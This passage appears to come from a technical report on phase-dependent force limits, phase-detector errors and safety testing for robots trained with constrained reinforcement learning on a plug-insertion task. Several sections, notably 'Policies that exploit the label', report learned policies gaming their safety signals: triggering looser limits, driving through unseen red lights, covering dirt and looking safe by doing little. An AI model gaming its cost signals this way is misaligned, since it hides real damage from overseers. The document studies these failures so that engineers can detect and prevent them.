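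Maldonado and colleagues describe a detector that distinguishes collisions from intended contacts by how fast the force changes, since force rises faster in a collision. It passes the torque signal through a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes another detector that combines wrist forces with motor currents.

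In the plug task, the 0.1 m per second collision described earlier raises the force to 14 N in 22 milliseconds, an average of about 640 N per second. A seating push that rises by 12 N over 0.2 seconds averages 60 N per second. A filter that samples the force hundreds of times per second could easily distinguish the two.

It would misclassify other contacts. A fingertip leaning on the housing wall while the commanded position advances at 35 mm per second loads the wall at only about 35 N per second, more slowly than the seating push. When a latch gives way, the plug can hit the bottom of the opening as abruptly as in a collision, even though the insertion has just succeeded.

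Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, subtract the force that the task should produce before checking for human contact. To estimate that force, they record the task five times without anyone touching the robot and fit a statistical model of the expected wrench at each moment. A recurrent network, which processes signals over time, then uses the remaining torque to detect whether a person is touching the arm, and a second one classifies whether that contact is intentional. They trained both networks only on free motion, but the subtraction let the networks work while the robot wiped a table.

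For the person who provided the training data, the first network classified 94% of the samples correctly and the second 89%. For four new people, they classified 89% and 82% correctly. Accidental contact was the harder class, with recall and precision both between 65% and 73% for the new people. Some of the errors came at the start of a contact, because the networks need several samples before they can classify it. The samples were 20 milliseconds apart, so an impact that peaks after 22 milliseconds would be past its peak before the networks could classify it.

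Detectors also have to trade sensitivity against false alarms. *CoPRE* (2026), which detects weak contact from an arm's built-in motor signals, reports contact only after several consecutive samples exceed a threshold. Three consecutive samples take 0.3 seconds at FR-VLA's ten readings per second but 3 milliseconds at 1,000 readings per second, so this check belongs in the fast control loop. However, samples taken very close together share much of their noise, so three in a row are weaker evidence than three spread over a longer time.

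Subtracting the expected force could also work for contact between parts if the model used different inputs. Lippi and colleagues' model predicts the force from the time since the task began, but a learned policy may search for two seconds in one attempt and six in the next. For the plug task, the model should instead predict the force from the phase and the plug's depth. A 12 N push would then be normal at 8 mm, where the plug is passing the electrical contacts, but suspicious at 2 mm, where it should still be sliding freely.

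## What a wrong phase label does: false costs and missed harm

A phase detector sometimes outputs the wrong phase, and the consequences depend on which two phases it confuses. Outputting "carry" during transport leaves the contact force limit at 5 N, but outputting "seat" during the approach raises it to 25 N while a fingertip passes a rim that cracks at 10 N.

In training, a wrong phase label can cause a false cost or missed harm. A false cost is a safety cost for harmless contact that the task required. Missed harm is harmful contact that adds no cost because the software applied the wrong limit. The software can avoid both in simulation by reading the true phase from the simulator, but on a real robot the label has to come from a detector.

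### Which confusions matter

The table covers only the push along the plug's axis. Each entry gives the range of pushes that the software misjudges. "No contact" stands for approach, carry and transport.

| True phase (push limit) | Label: no contact or search (5 N) | Label: insert or placement (8 N) | Label: seat (25 N) | Label: recovery (no push) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact (5 N) | Right limit | Missed, 5–8 N | Missed, 5–25 N | Little effect |
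| Search (5 N) | Right limit | Missed, 5–8 N | Missed, 5–25 N | False cost, up to 5 N |
| Insert or placement (8 N) | False cost, 5–8 N | Right limit | Missed, 8–25 N | False cost, up to 8 N |
| Seat (25 N) | False cost, 5–25 N | False cost, 8–25 N | Right limit | False cost, up to 25 N |
| Recovery (no push) | Missed, up to 5 N | Missed, up to 8 N | Missed, up to 25 N | Right limit |

A wrong phase label creates false costs if its limit is too low and hides violations if its limit is too high. Some hidden violations do no damage. For example, a 7 N knock on the rim uses up part of the safety margin but stays below the 10 N that cracks the rim. The serious entries are in the "seat" column, so that label needs much stronger evidence than the others.

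A wrong phase label can also distort the grip-force cost. If the detector still outputs "transport" after the fingers have opened over the tray, the grip force is 7 N below the transport band, which adds a false cost of 7 at each time step. If it outputs "release" while the unit is in the air, the lower grip limit no longer applies, so a loosening grip adds no cost until the unit falls.

A wrong label changes the cost only when the force lies between the limit for the true phase and the limit for the labeled phase. In the middle of transport the force is close to zero, so even a badly wrong label usually has no effect. Between insert and seat, the push climbs from under 8 N to 20 N in a fraction of a second, so a few mislabeled time steps there almost certainly change the cost. Detectors such as *FR-VLA* also make most of their errors at phase boundaries.

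The three cases below use 10 time steps per second, and their numbers are illustrative.

### Late onset: charging for a proper push

Suppose the plug is seating properly with a push of 15 N, but the detector outputs "search" for the first three steps. The push exceeds the 5 N search limit by 10 N at each step, which adds a false cost of 30 newton-steps to a faultless insertion.

If the budget is 10 and the step size is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.01 × (30 − 10) = 0.2 per update. After 17 updates it is 3.4, and the penalty for one insertion is 3.4 × 30 = 102. If completing the task earns a reward of 100, the policy gets a higher return by leaving the plug out of the housing. To stay within the budget on average, it can complete only one attempt in three. The training log would show the cost falling to its target, as it does when training goes well.

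*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows the effect of an excessive multiplier. Teams of simulated agents were trained to win StarCraft battles, with a safety cost for casualties. When cost and reward had equal weight in the policy update, the agents incurred less than half the cost of agents trained without regard to it, and won more often. When the cost weight was five times as large, they avoided combat and won no battles. False costs can push the multiplier that high, but the costs in this experiment were correct, so it demonstrates only what happens once the multiplier is too high.

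A policy can also look safe because it does little. In a simulated driving test in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, adding image-based signals to training cut the share of episodes with very high cost from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the episodes with those signals had no cost and hardly any reward, compared with 5.2% without them. The paper concludes that part of the improvement may come from less active policies.

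Raising the budget from 10 to 40 to allow for the false cost works only until the policy learns to hold its push at 5 N before the label changes. The false cost then disappears, and the policy can use the spare 30 newton-steps for real harm, such as pressing on the rim with 15 N for three steps in every attempt.

A policy can wait for the label to change only if it receives the label as an input. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, tested policies under safety rules that depend on earlier events and found that a policy without a summary of those events couldn't fully comply. Giving the policy the label therefore helps, but it also makes the label easier to exploit.

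### Late release: a knock that costs nothing

After seating, the unit rises off the fixture and transport begins, but the detector still outputs "seat". The unit then hits a clamp with 20 N for two steps. This is 15 N over the transport limit of 5 N, so the penalty should be 30 newton-steps, but it is zero because the seating limit of 25 N is applied instead. A policy trained with both errors receives a penalty of 30 for a harmless push and none for a knock, when it should be the other way round.

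Any rule that waits for the force to stay low before it ends the contact label adds a delay. With *FR-VLA*'s half-second wait, an arm moving at 0.1 m per second travels 50 mm before the label changes. A knock during the wait raises the force again and restarts it, so the looser limit lasts even longer.

The multiplier can't correct this because it responds only to costs that the software records. If all the harm happens under the wrong label, the recorded cost stays below the budget and the multiplier falls to zero.

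One possible correction is to set the multiplier from inspected damage, such as the number of cracked housings per hundred attempts. Shmueli and Shperberg do something similar. They train policies on costs predicted by a learned model but adjust the multiplier using costs measured in real episodes, so it can compensate if the model underestimates every cost by the same factor. A wrong phase label, however, leaves some knocks at full cost and sets others to zero. Raising the multiplier would increase the penalty for false costs but still add none for the knocks set to zero.

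Missed harm is harder to notice when it comes from rare, violent events. Suppose 95 of 100 attempts each have a cost of 2 newton-steps, and the other five each include a collision and have a cost of 300. The average is 16.9, which exceeds a budget of 10. If wrong labels hide the collisions and every attempt is recorded as 2, the average falls to 2 and the policy seems safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a similar failure when a model learns costs from preferences between examples of behaviour. When a few true costs are very large, a commonly used model underestimates the average cost, so training wrongly treats the limit as met.

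### Circular labelling: a collision that raises its own limit

Suppose the hand leans on the housing with 18 N for one second during the approach. That is ten steps at 13 N over the 5 N approach limit, so the penalty should be 130 newton-steps. A simple detector takes three readings above 5 N as the start of insertion and switches to the 25 N limit from the fourth step. The penalty is then only 39 newton-steps, because exceeding the approach limit was enough to raise it.

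Labelling the recording afterwards can make this worse. If the script backdates the contact label to the first of the three readings, the collision incurs no penalty.

FR-VLA's script ignores contact events that peak below 8 N. If its labels set the limits, a 6 N touch during the approach would count as free motion and incur a cost of 1 per step, while a harder collision of 18 N would count as contact and incur no cost. Because the contact label lasts until the final release, an early collision above 8 N would also loosen the limits for the carry and search phases.

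The danger comes from reusing FR-VLA's labels in a safety cost. This isn't a fault in FR-VLA, which doesn't use them to set limits. Switching to a camera doesn't fully remove the danger, because a network trained on those labels can learn that a fingertip pressed against a wall looks like contact.

A collision can also make later phase labels wrong. According to *PhaForce*, hitting the rim too hard can make a connector slip and rotate substantially in the gripper. The gripper's position then no longer gives the connector's position, and a detector that relies on the gripper's position will estimate depth and alignment incorrectly for the rest of the attempt.

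### Policies that exploit the label

The wrong labels in the cases above are accidental, but training can teach the policy to cause them, because it tries many movements and repeats those that earn more reward. With the force-triggered detector, the policy could press on the rim with 5.1 N for three steps, at a total cost of 0.3, and then push with up to 25 N at no further cost.

The clearest evidence comes from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A reward machine is an automaton like the constraint automaton for the plug task, except that its states determine rewards. Li and colleagues trained policies that got their information about the machine's current state from an unreliable detector.

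In one task, a simulated vehicle had to fetch a package from beyond a traffic light and bring it home. Its only camera faced forward, so it couldn't see the light when it reversed through the junction. The light was red less than half the time, so a detector that always chose the likelier answer reported that the vehicle hadn't run a red light. The policy learned to reverse through the junction, often on red. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, points out that this can happen even with the best possible detector, because the image doesn't show the light's colour.

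Similarly, in the plug task, if the hand blocks the camera's view of the opening, a detector may fall back on the most common label for that part of the task. If this lowers the penalty for collisions, the policy may learn to block the view.

Using probabilities instead of a single label solved the traffic-light problem but created another. In a mining task, the detector gave a 30% chance that a certain square contained gold. The estimated chance of having found gold rose to 51% after two digs there and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, even though digging again couldn't help because the square either had gold or didn't. The policy dug in the same place repeatedly and then headed for the depot.

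The error was to treat repeated readings as independent evidence. In the plug task, suppose a blurred image gives a 10% chance at each step that the plug has entered the opening. If the software treated ten such readings as independent, it would calculate a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the plug had entered, even though the plug had been sitting still on the rim.

Li and colleagues' best method trained a network to predict the machine's state from the whole history, so that it could learn which readings repeat each other. It performed well in all four tasks, but it needs labelled data. In the three larger tasks, the network learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the true state. They warn that such a network may do badly on transitions that the data rarely contain. For the plug task, those would include recovery and collisions with the rim, where a wrong label matters most.

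These policies received the true reward during training, and the detector's mistakes affected only their inputs. With a phase-based safety cost, a wrong label would also change the penalty, so the policy would probably have a stronger incentive to exploit the detector's mistakes.

A designer can penalize a known trick directly. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a cleaning agent can raise its measured score by covering dirt instead of removing it. Training penalizes the agent whenever it covers dirt, and again if it is still carrying undelivered dirt at the end. The equivalent here would be a penalty for every "seat" label that ends without a seated plug. That would also penalize a genuine attempt in which the plug jams, and it would not address tricks that nobody has anticipated.

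### Which error does more damage to learning

There is little direct evidence on wrong force limits, but several experiments have added errors to rewards. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at controlled rates and found that undeserved rewards slowed learning much more than missing ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reached the same conclusion with rewards for following instructions. Learning failed entirely when the agent could earn the reward for a later step without completing the earlier ones.

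A false cost raises a multiplier that applies to every later contact. If the policy then stops touching the housing, it produces no more examples of proper insertion, which makes its mistake hard to unlearn. A missed cost resembles an undeserved reward, because the policy gains from something it should avoid, while a false cost resembles a missing reward. This analogy suggests that missed harm should distort training more, but it is imperfect because a missing reward leaves the other rewards unchanged.

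Both errors occur with current vision-language models. *RoboReward* (2026) reports how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, scored recordings of robot tasks from 1 to 5. The model gave only 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and 5 to one that should have placed a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

Even rare errors add up over an attempt. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to supply the events that drive a reward machine, and also tested artificially flipped labels in a simple grid world. With a 2% flip rate, policies that treated every label as correct succeeded in 55% of attempts at one task and 70% at another, compared with 99% and 95% without the added errors. If the plug task takes 15 seconds and each of its 150 steps has a 2% chance of a false event, the chance of at least one is 95%. An automaton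 that never goes back would then stay wrong until the end of the attempt.

In one robot task that involved closing and locking a drawer and a window, policies succeeded in 53% of attempts with the model's labels and 97% with true labels. Only this task required recognising that the drawer and window were closed, and the model labelled those states least reliably. Average accuracy across all labels would not have revealed this weakness.

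These experiments concern task rewards, and research on safety costs often leaves out labelling errors. For example, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) takes its safety labels from the benchmark's own cost function so that such errors don't confound its results. That is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it provides little evidence about training with an unreliable phase detector.

### Remedies and their price

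The next table applies several remedies to the three cases, with charges in newton-steps. For the last three rows, suppose the detector gives a 90% chance of seating and a 10% chance of a phase with a 5 N limit.

| Method | Proper 15 N push, 3 steps | 20 N knock in transport, 2 steps | 18 N collision in approach, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge | 0 | 30 | 130 |
| Force-triggered label | 30 | 0 | 39 |
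| Gates that measure depth and height | 0 | 30 | 130 |
| Force-triggered label with a three-step grace period | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strictest plausible limit | 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Belief-weighted limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief-weighted charge | 3 | 3 | 13 |

Only the gates that measure depth and height are correct in all three cases, because a collision can't open them through force alone. The seat gate opens only when the tip is 6 mm below the point of first touch, which a fingertip pressing on an intact rim never reaches. The sideways nudge at the start of the insert phase uses force, but pushing down hard doesn't help to pass it.

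The table assumes accurate measurements. If the plug has slipped between the fingers, the 25 N limit can apply too soon. A gate that opens one step late causes a smaller error. For example, a 15 N push judged against the 8 N insertion limit receives a penalty of 7.

A direct command is another source of independent evidence. The controller in *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) has an "engage" mode, which lets the tool touch things, and a "protective" mode, which prevents all contact during transport. This works well when a person or a task program chooses the mode, but if a learned policy chose it, the policy would be setting its own limit.

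Transition gates can also reject a label that is impossible at that point in the task. The reward machines of Parac, Ardon and colleagues include physical preconditions, such as unlocking a drawer before opening it, so a false "drawer open" can't complete the task by itself. Their method also uses probabilities for each stage and rules about which observations can occur together. On a task that required opening a drawer and a window, it succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 59% when every label was treated as correct and 49% when probabilities were used without the extra structure. The difference between 59% and 49% is within the variation between training runs, but the probabilities clearly weren't enough by themselves.

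For the plug task, the rule would be that "seat" can follow only "insert". If a gate wrongly rejects a phase change, the old limit stays in force. In Liu and colleagues' switching study, a rejected request stays pending. During training, the same delay would penalize a proper push, as in the late-onset case, so stricter gates reduce missed harm partly by creating false costs.

A grace period that ignores the first three steps of contact removes the false cost of late onset. It also ignores the most dangerous part of a collision, since the first impact can peak within 22 milliseconds. Capping the force during the grace period doesn't help much, because the cap would have to be above 15 N to allow the proper push and below 10 N to protect the rim.

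A short grace period is more reasonable for sensor errors. In *VibeCheck* (2025), a robot that uses sound sensing to insert pegs treats an almost immediate contact detection as false and repeats the measurement, which is safer than ignoring the reading.

During training, the software can wait until the attempt ends before deciding whether to apply the penalty. It records the 30 newton-steps, then cancels them if the measured depth shows that the plug was inside the opening when they were recorded. A successful insertion isn't enough to cancel them, because a robot can crack the rim and still seat the plug. The controller can't wait in this way because it has to act before the outcome is known.

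A person could review the doubtful contacts, but would have to mark individual time steps. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) infers costs from people's judgments of whole stretches of behaviour. An unsafe stretch usually contains some harmless steps, which bias the estimated cost. The paper's guarantee that these errors disappear holds only when each judgment covers a single step.

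**The strictest plausible limit** is the lowest limit among the phases that remain reasonably likely. Using it catches both harmful contacts, but it also penalizes the proper push in full for as long as the phase is uncertain. In a controller this may mean a short pause, but in training it makes the multiplier rise again.

Suppose the software assigns a probability of 0.9 to a phase with a 25 N limit and 0.1 to a phase with a 5 N limit. Averaging the limits by probability gives 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 = 23 N, and none of the three contacts is penalized. The software should average the penalties instead. A 15 N contact has a penalty of 10 per step under the 5 N limit and none under the 25 N limit, so its weighted penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1 per step.

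This is correct on average if the probabilities are accurate. Out of 100 such steps, 10 would belong to the stricter phase and should each receive a penalty of 10, for a total of 100. A penalty of 1 on every step gives the same total, but most of it falls on harmless contact.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to compute extra rewards that guide the policy from one stage to the next. With noisy event detectors, the method did about as well as methods with hand-written reward machines.

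The average stops being correct once the policy exploits it. If training leads the policy to a kind of collision that the detector always rates as 90% likely to be seating, each of those collisions receives a tenth of the penalty it should. The detector's probabilities may have been accurate for the original mix of contacts, but training has changed that mix. The engineer therefore has to retrain the detector on the policy's recent attempts, using labels from independent evidence.

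### Deciding whether to charge a doubtful contact

Sometimes the software has to choose between charging a contact and letting it pass. Let p be the chance that the stricter limit applies and the contact is harmful. If M is the damage from missed harm and F is the damage from a false cost, charging is better when

p · M > (1 − p) · F

If there is a 10% chance that the phase is approach, penalizing a 15 N contact is worthwhile only if missed harm is more than nine times as bad as a false cost. At 50%, missed harm only has to be worse than a false cost, and at 1% it has to be more than 99 times as bad.

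The relative severity of missed harm and false alarms differs between the controller and training. On a real robot, missed harm may be a cracked housing and a false alarm may be a repeated attempt. If a cracked housing is as bad as 40 repeated attempts, the controller should apply the stricter limit whenever p is above 1/41, or about 2.4%. At 10%, it should clearly use the stricter limit of 5 N.

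In simulated training no real housing breaks, and one missed penalty among thousands does little damage unless the policy learns to repeat the unpenalized action. False penalties can stop the policy from attempting the insertion at all. A missed penalty may well be less than nine times as harmful as a false one, in which case the software shouldn't apply the full penalty when there is only a 10% probability that the stricter limit applies. The same detector output can therefore justify a strict limit in the controller and a smaller, probability-weighted penalty in training.

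It is often better to reduce the doubt first, for example by having the robot ease off and nudge the plug gently sideways before pushing harder. Suppose a plug in the opening always passes this test, and the other possible contacts pass it 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the stricter limit applies falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and keeping that limit would be worthwhile only if missed harm were more than 180 times as bad as a false cost.

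## Testing the limits and the phase detector before use

An engineer can find many false penalties and missed harmful contacts before they affect a policy. Testing involves four steps: replaying good demonstrations, staging harmful contacts, shifting the phase boundaries and retraining with wrong labels.

### Replaying good demonstrations

The procedure starts with recordings in which the plug task succeeded and an inspection afterwards found no damage. The software runs the recorded forces, images and arm positions through the phase detector and the cost formula. Since the inspection found no damage, any penalty the formula assigns needs an explanation.

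To find the cause of each penalty, the engineer recomputes it with the true phase, which a person can mark from the video and the measured depth. If the penalty disappears, the detector was wrong. If it remains, either the limit is too low or the demonstrator pressed harder than necessary. For example, a 7 N touch on the rim is harder than necessary and should be penalized, even though it did not damage the rim.

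*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety monitor on human demonstrations of simulated kitchen tasks. The monitor reported violations in 0.73% of its checks, compared with 6.6% for learned policies. A person reviewed all 81 violations the monitor found in demonstrations from two simulators and agreed with every one. A rate of zero would have been suspicious, because human operators do bump into things and a broken monitor would also report nothing.

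Good demonstrations provide little evidence about missed harm. The reviewer also agreed with the monitor on 19 cases it had passed, but even if those were a random sample, up to 15% of the passed cases could be misses (with 95% confidence).

### Staging harmful contacts

Next, the engineer deliberately causes harmful contacts in every phase and counts those that add no penalty. This is easy in simulation. On the real robot, a metal dummy on a force sensor can replace the housing so that nothing cracks. The contacts could include a fingertip on the rim during the approach, a plug jammed at a slant during seating and a unit dropped during transport. The engineer should stage collisions as fast knocks and slow presses, because a detector may catch only one of the two.

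Huang and colleagues' monitor shows why the tests need to include fast knocks. It ignores forbidden contact until it has lasted more than 20 frames (one second). With that tolerance, the monitor agreed with the reviewer on all the reviewed cases, and doubling the tolerance reduced agreement to 75%. But the monitor would miss the 44-millisecond collision that cracks a housing, and replaying good demonstrations wouldn't reveal the problem.

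Short violations are common. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the longest stretch above the force limit typically lasted one 50-millisecond step in tabletop tasks and four steps in kitchen tasks. Counting only violations that lasted at least two steps removed 64% of the tabletop force violations and 30% of the kitchen ones.

Each harmful contact in the test set also needs a harmless counterpart, because a detector that flags every contact would get a perfect score on harmful contacts alone. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to the 97 simulated tasks in *SafeStage*. They kept a task only if a robot could complete it safely and the obvious unsafe method triggered the safety check.

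They also compared their automatic checks with human judgments of 240 videos. The published percentages imply that the checks missed 2 of 162 unsafe runs (about 1%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 78 safe runs (9%). Luo and colleagues note that people may overlook brief contacts on video. A staged contact with a measured force is a better reference than human judgment.

### How many tests the counts need

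Suppose the software misses 3 of 60 harmful contacts staged during the approach, a miss rate of 5%. The Wilson interval, which Fan and colleagues also use, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and n = 60, the Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.5% to 10.5%, which includes impossible negative rates. With 600 tests and the same miss rate, the Wilson interval narrows to between 3.5% and 7.0%.

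If the software misses nothing in 59 tests, the engineer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. Running 60 tests in each of the twelve phases takes 720 tests, which is practical in simulation. On the real robot, the engineer could concentrate on the phases where a false "seat" label would let a knock crack the rim.

The engineer should count attempts or visits to a phase, not time steps, because neighbouring steps among the 300 in an attempt are so similar that they add little evidence. Rare phases require more attempts. If one attempt in ten enters recovery, observing 60 recoveries takes about 600 ordinary attempts, unless the engineer jams the plug deliberately.

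Even a perfect test score is only statistical evidence, which *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* distinguishes from a formal guarantee. The score covers only the kinds of contact that the engineer thought to test.

### Shifting the phase boundaries

The engineer can find out how precise the detector has to be by having the software replay the same recordings with the true phase boundaries shifted by a set number of steps. This requires no new attempts, and any change in the counts must come from the shift.

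The table shows how a late phase label affects two illustrative contacts at 20 steps per second. In the first, a proper push rises from 8 N to 20 N over the first four steps of seating and stays there. If the seating label comes late, the software still applies the 8 N insertion limit. In the second, the unit hits a clamp with 20 N on the fourth and fifth steps after seating ends. If the label changes late, the software still applies the 25 N seating limit instead of the 5 N limit. The charges are in newton-steps and use the highest force in each step.

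| Delay of the label | False cost for the proper push | Cost missed for the knock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 step | 3 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 9 | 0 |
| 4 steps | 30 | 15 |
| 8 steps | 78 | 30 |

A budget of 10 newton-steps per insertion allows a two-step delay but not a four-step one, so the detector has to recognise seating within about 0.1 seconds. The number of newton-steps missed depends on when the knock happens, so the engineer should stage knocks at several moments after each boundary. *FR-VLA*'s half-second wait would hide this knock completely.

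The engineer should also test with the phase boundaries moved earlier. If the label changes to "seat" too early, excess force on the rim goes undetected. If it changes to "lift" too early, each remaining step of a 20 N push adds a false penalty of 15.

### Retraining with the wrong labels

Tests on recordings can't show how a policy will adapt to the force penalties. The last step is to train the same policy several times in simulation, with the true phase labels, with the detector's labels, and with labels delayed by two, four and eight steps. A version trained with one force limit for the whole task provides a baseline.

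The final evaluation must use the simulator's true phase for every version, because otherwise a policy that has learned to exploit the detector will look safe.

The engineer should compare how the policies push, as well as their success and damage. If one version often stops short of seating the plug while its recorded cost stays within budget, false costs are the likely reason. If a policy holds its push at 5 N until the label changes, this suggests that it has learned the detector's timing. If contact with the rim becomes more frequent just before "seat" labels, the policy may have learned to use that contact to trigger the label.

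One training run per version isn't enough to compare versions reliably. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones. Its safe rate was 85.0% before fine-tuning, and three runs of the same method raised it to 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. With that much variation, an engineer would need roughly seven runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points.

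### How 2026 benchmarks score safety limits

In recent benchmarks, robots often completed tasks unsafely. In Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop attempts, but 18% to 28% of their attempts broke a safety rule. In the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke a rule. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6% to 21% of successes were unsafe, and Luo and colleagues report 71% in tasks designed so that the direct route is unsafe.

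These percentages aren't comparable, because the tasks and rules differ. They also depend heavily on the chosen limits. When Fan and colleagues lowered their force limit from 200 N to 100 N, the average share of safe attempts fell from 78% to 61% in the tabletop tasks and from 49% to 26% in the kitchen.

SafeVLA-Bench checks only the rules that suit each task, and if a rule conflicts with one part of a task, the benchmark drops it for the whole attempt. Putting a wine bottle into a rack requires a tilt of about 60°, so the benchmark doesn't check tilt in that task, even while the robot is carrying the bottle. In another task, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a coffee pot on it. Turning the knob would break the rule against moving other objects, so the benchmark doesn't apply that rule at all, even while the robot places the pot. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids false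 violations but can miss real ones.

A phase table would suspend the rule only in the phase where it conflicts. SafeVLA-Bench already does something similar in other tasks by applying the tilt rule only while the robot holds the object more than 5 cm up.

Huang and colleagues write rules about the order of events, such as keeping a stable grasp until release, and compile each rule into an automaton. A simple automaton would stay in its failed state after one violation and miss later ones, so they add a recovery condition that resets it. This lets them count repeated violations and measure how long each lasts. But the contact rule has no force threshold, so a light touch and a hard blow count the same if they last equally long.

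They also divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied. Different training raised one model's success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%, while its violations stayed at about 5 per 100 occasions. For the plug task, the equivalent measure is the number of violations per visit to a phase.

Peng and colleagues show what happens without such a correction. Policies with no training on their tasks seemed safe in 78% to 83% of attempts, mainly because they often did nothing. When they did engage with the task, 30% to 54% of attempts contained a violation. After training on safe demonstrations, one VLA engaged in 84% of attempts, up from 41%, and the violation rate among those attempts fell from 54% to 21%. Over all attempts, the rate fell only from about 22% to 18%, which hides most of the improvement.

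Luo and colleagues group hazards by when they arise. Some exist before the robot moves anything, such as a bottle leaning on the can the robot must pick up. Others arise during the movement or remain after it. To detect those that remain, the simulation holds the robot still for five seconds after the task succeeds and checks whether anything slides or falls. The plug task could use the same check after release, when a badly placed unit may tip off the tray.

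Each task is assigned to the earliest stage at which the robot should have acted differently for safety, so one mistake is not counted several times. If a knock during the approach shifts the housing and later makes the plug jam, the task is assigned to the approach.

### Checking that the cost follows damage

A force limit is useful only if exceeding it makes damage more likely. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, provide a way to check this in simulation. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses some at every step in which the load on it exceeds a threshold:

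load = αF∥ + βF⊥

damage = Λ · max(load − threshold, 0)

F∥ is the contact force along the object's direction of acceleration and is large in impacts. F⊥ is the remaining force and is large when something squeezes or presses the object steadily. The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each component, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up.

The engineer can run every staged contact through this model and compare the damage with the safety cost. With illustrative thresholds of 10 N for the rim and 50 N for the base, the 40 N collision from the earlier comparison damages the rim, and the 27 N seating push does not damage the base. A yes-or-no cost fails this check because it is higher for the push than for the collision. The simulator must treat the rim and the base as separate parts, since a single threshold for the whole housing would have the same problem as a single force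 limit.

Balaji and colleagues set the parameters by hand and describe the model as an approximation. Their wine glass has a threshold of 15 N and a Λ of 100, so a load of 16 N destroys it in one step. Their default object has a threshold of 30 N and a Λ of 0.1, so a load of 40 N removes one point of health per step. They count a task as safe only if every object's health stays above 95, so five such steps on the default object would make the task unsafe.

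If the engineer takes the damage thresholds from the same breakage tests as the force limits, some agreement is guaranteed. A stronger check is to stage contacts on spare housings, inspect the housings for cracks, and see whether the cracked ones were assigned higher costs than the intact ones.

### What to report beside success

For each phase, a test report should give the number of attempts that reached it, the share of time the force was above the band, and the share of time it was below. The two shares should be reported separately, like *PhaForce*'s measures of over-pressure and under-pressure, because a loose grip and a crushing one need different corrections.

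As well as the time spent above the band, the report needs the worst excess in each phase, because even a brief excess can be harmful. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a typical attempt that broke the force limit spent less than 2% of its steps above it.

A policy can break the rules less often than others but more severely. In the kitchen tasks, the VLA π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies, at 12.3% of attempts, but the most severe violations on average. It succeeded in only 32.4% of attempts, which limited how many unsafe successes it could have. Fan and colleagues' severity score for force rises from 0 at the limit to a maximum of 1 at twice the limit, so it distinguishes 201 N from 400 N but scores 400 N and 500 N the same. For the plug task, the score should reach 1 at the force that causes damage.

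Testers should report the phase detector's accuracy near phase boundaries separately from its overall accuracy. A detector that mislabels three steps at each of the plug task's ten boundaries is correct on 90% of all steps, but on only 70% of the 100 steps closest to a boundary. Testers should also report whether the wrong labels were early or late and which phases the detector confused.

### Moving the limits to a real robot

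Simulated forces are more reliable for steady pushes than for impacts. The force of a steady push depends mainly on the controller's settings, which the simulation can copy exactly, while the force of an impact also depends on the stiffness of the two surfaces, which often has to be guessed. If the real contact is four times as stiff as assumed, an impact at the 35 mm per second speed limit reaches about 10 N instead of 5 N, which can crack the rim.

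The simulator's calculations add further error. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo, the physics engine they used, computes contact once per simulation step. This smooths out brief force peaks, and the force values partly depend on the engine.

A wrist sensor also misses some contacts that the simulator records, such as a dropped plug hitting the housing, because neither object is in the hand.

The available hardware tests provide little evidence about force accuracy. Fan and colleagues tried two of their rules on a low-cost arm with no usable force sensing and judged the results from video. They found 4 unsafe successes among 26, which is consistent with a true rate between 6% and 34%. Balaji and colleagues moved two kinds of policy from simulation to a real Franka arm, with 20 trials each. Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% of trials to 15% when the training data excluded demonstrations that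 did damage. Balaji and colleagues judged safety by visible events such as toppled bottles and spilled water, so the result suggests that safer behaviour can carry over even if the simulated forces are wrong. Peng and colleagues found only partial agreement between simulation and a real Franka.

An engineer can measure the difference between simulated and real contact forces by tapping and pressing the metal dummy at several speeds and repeating the same movements in simulation. If the simulated taps reach 70% of the measured force, the 5 N approach limit should become 3.5 N during training in simulation, while the limit in the real controller stays at 5 N. Sensor noise can shift phase boundaries that the detector found correctly in simulation, so the engineer should then repeat the demonstration and staged-contact tests on the real robot, starting at low speed.
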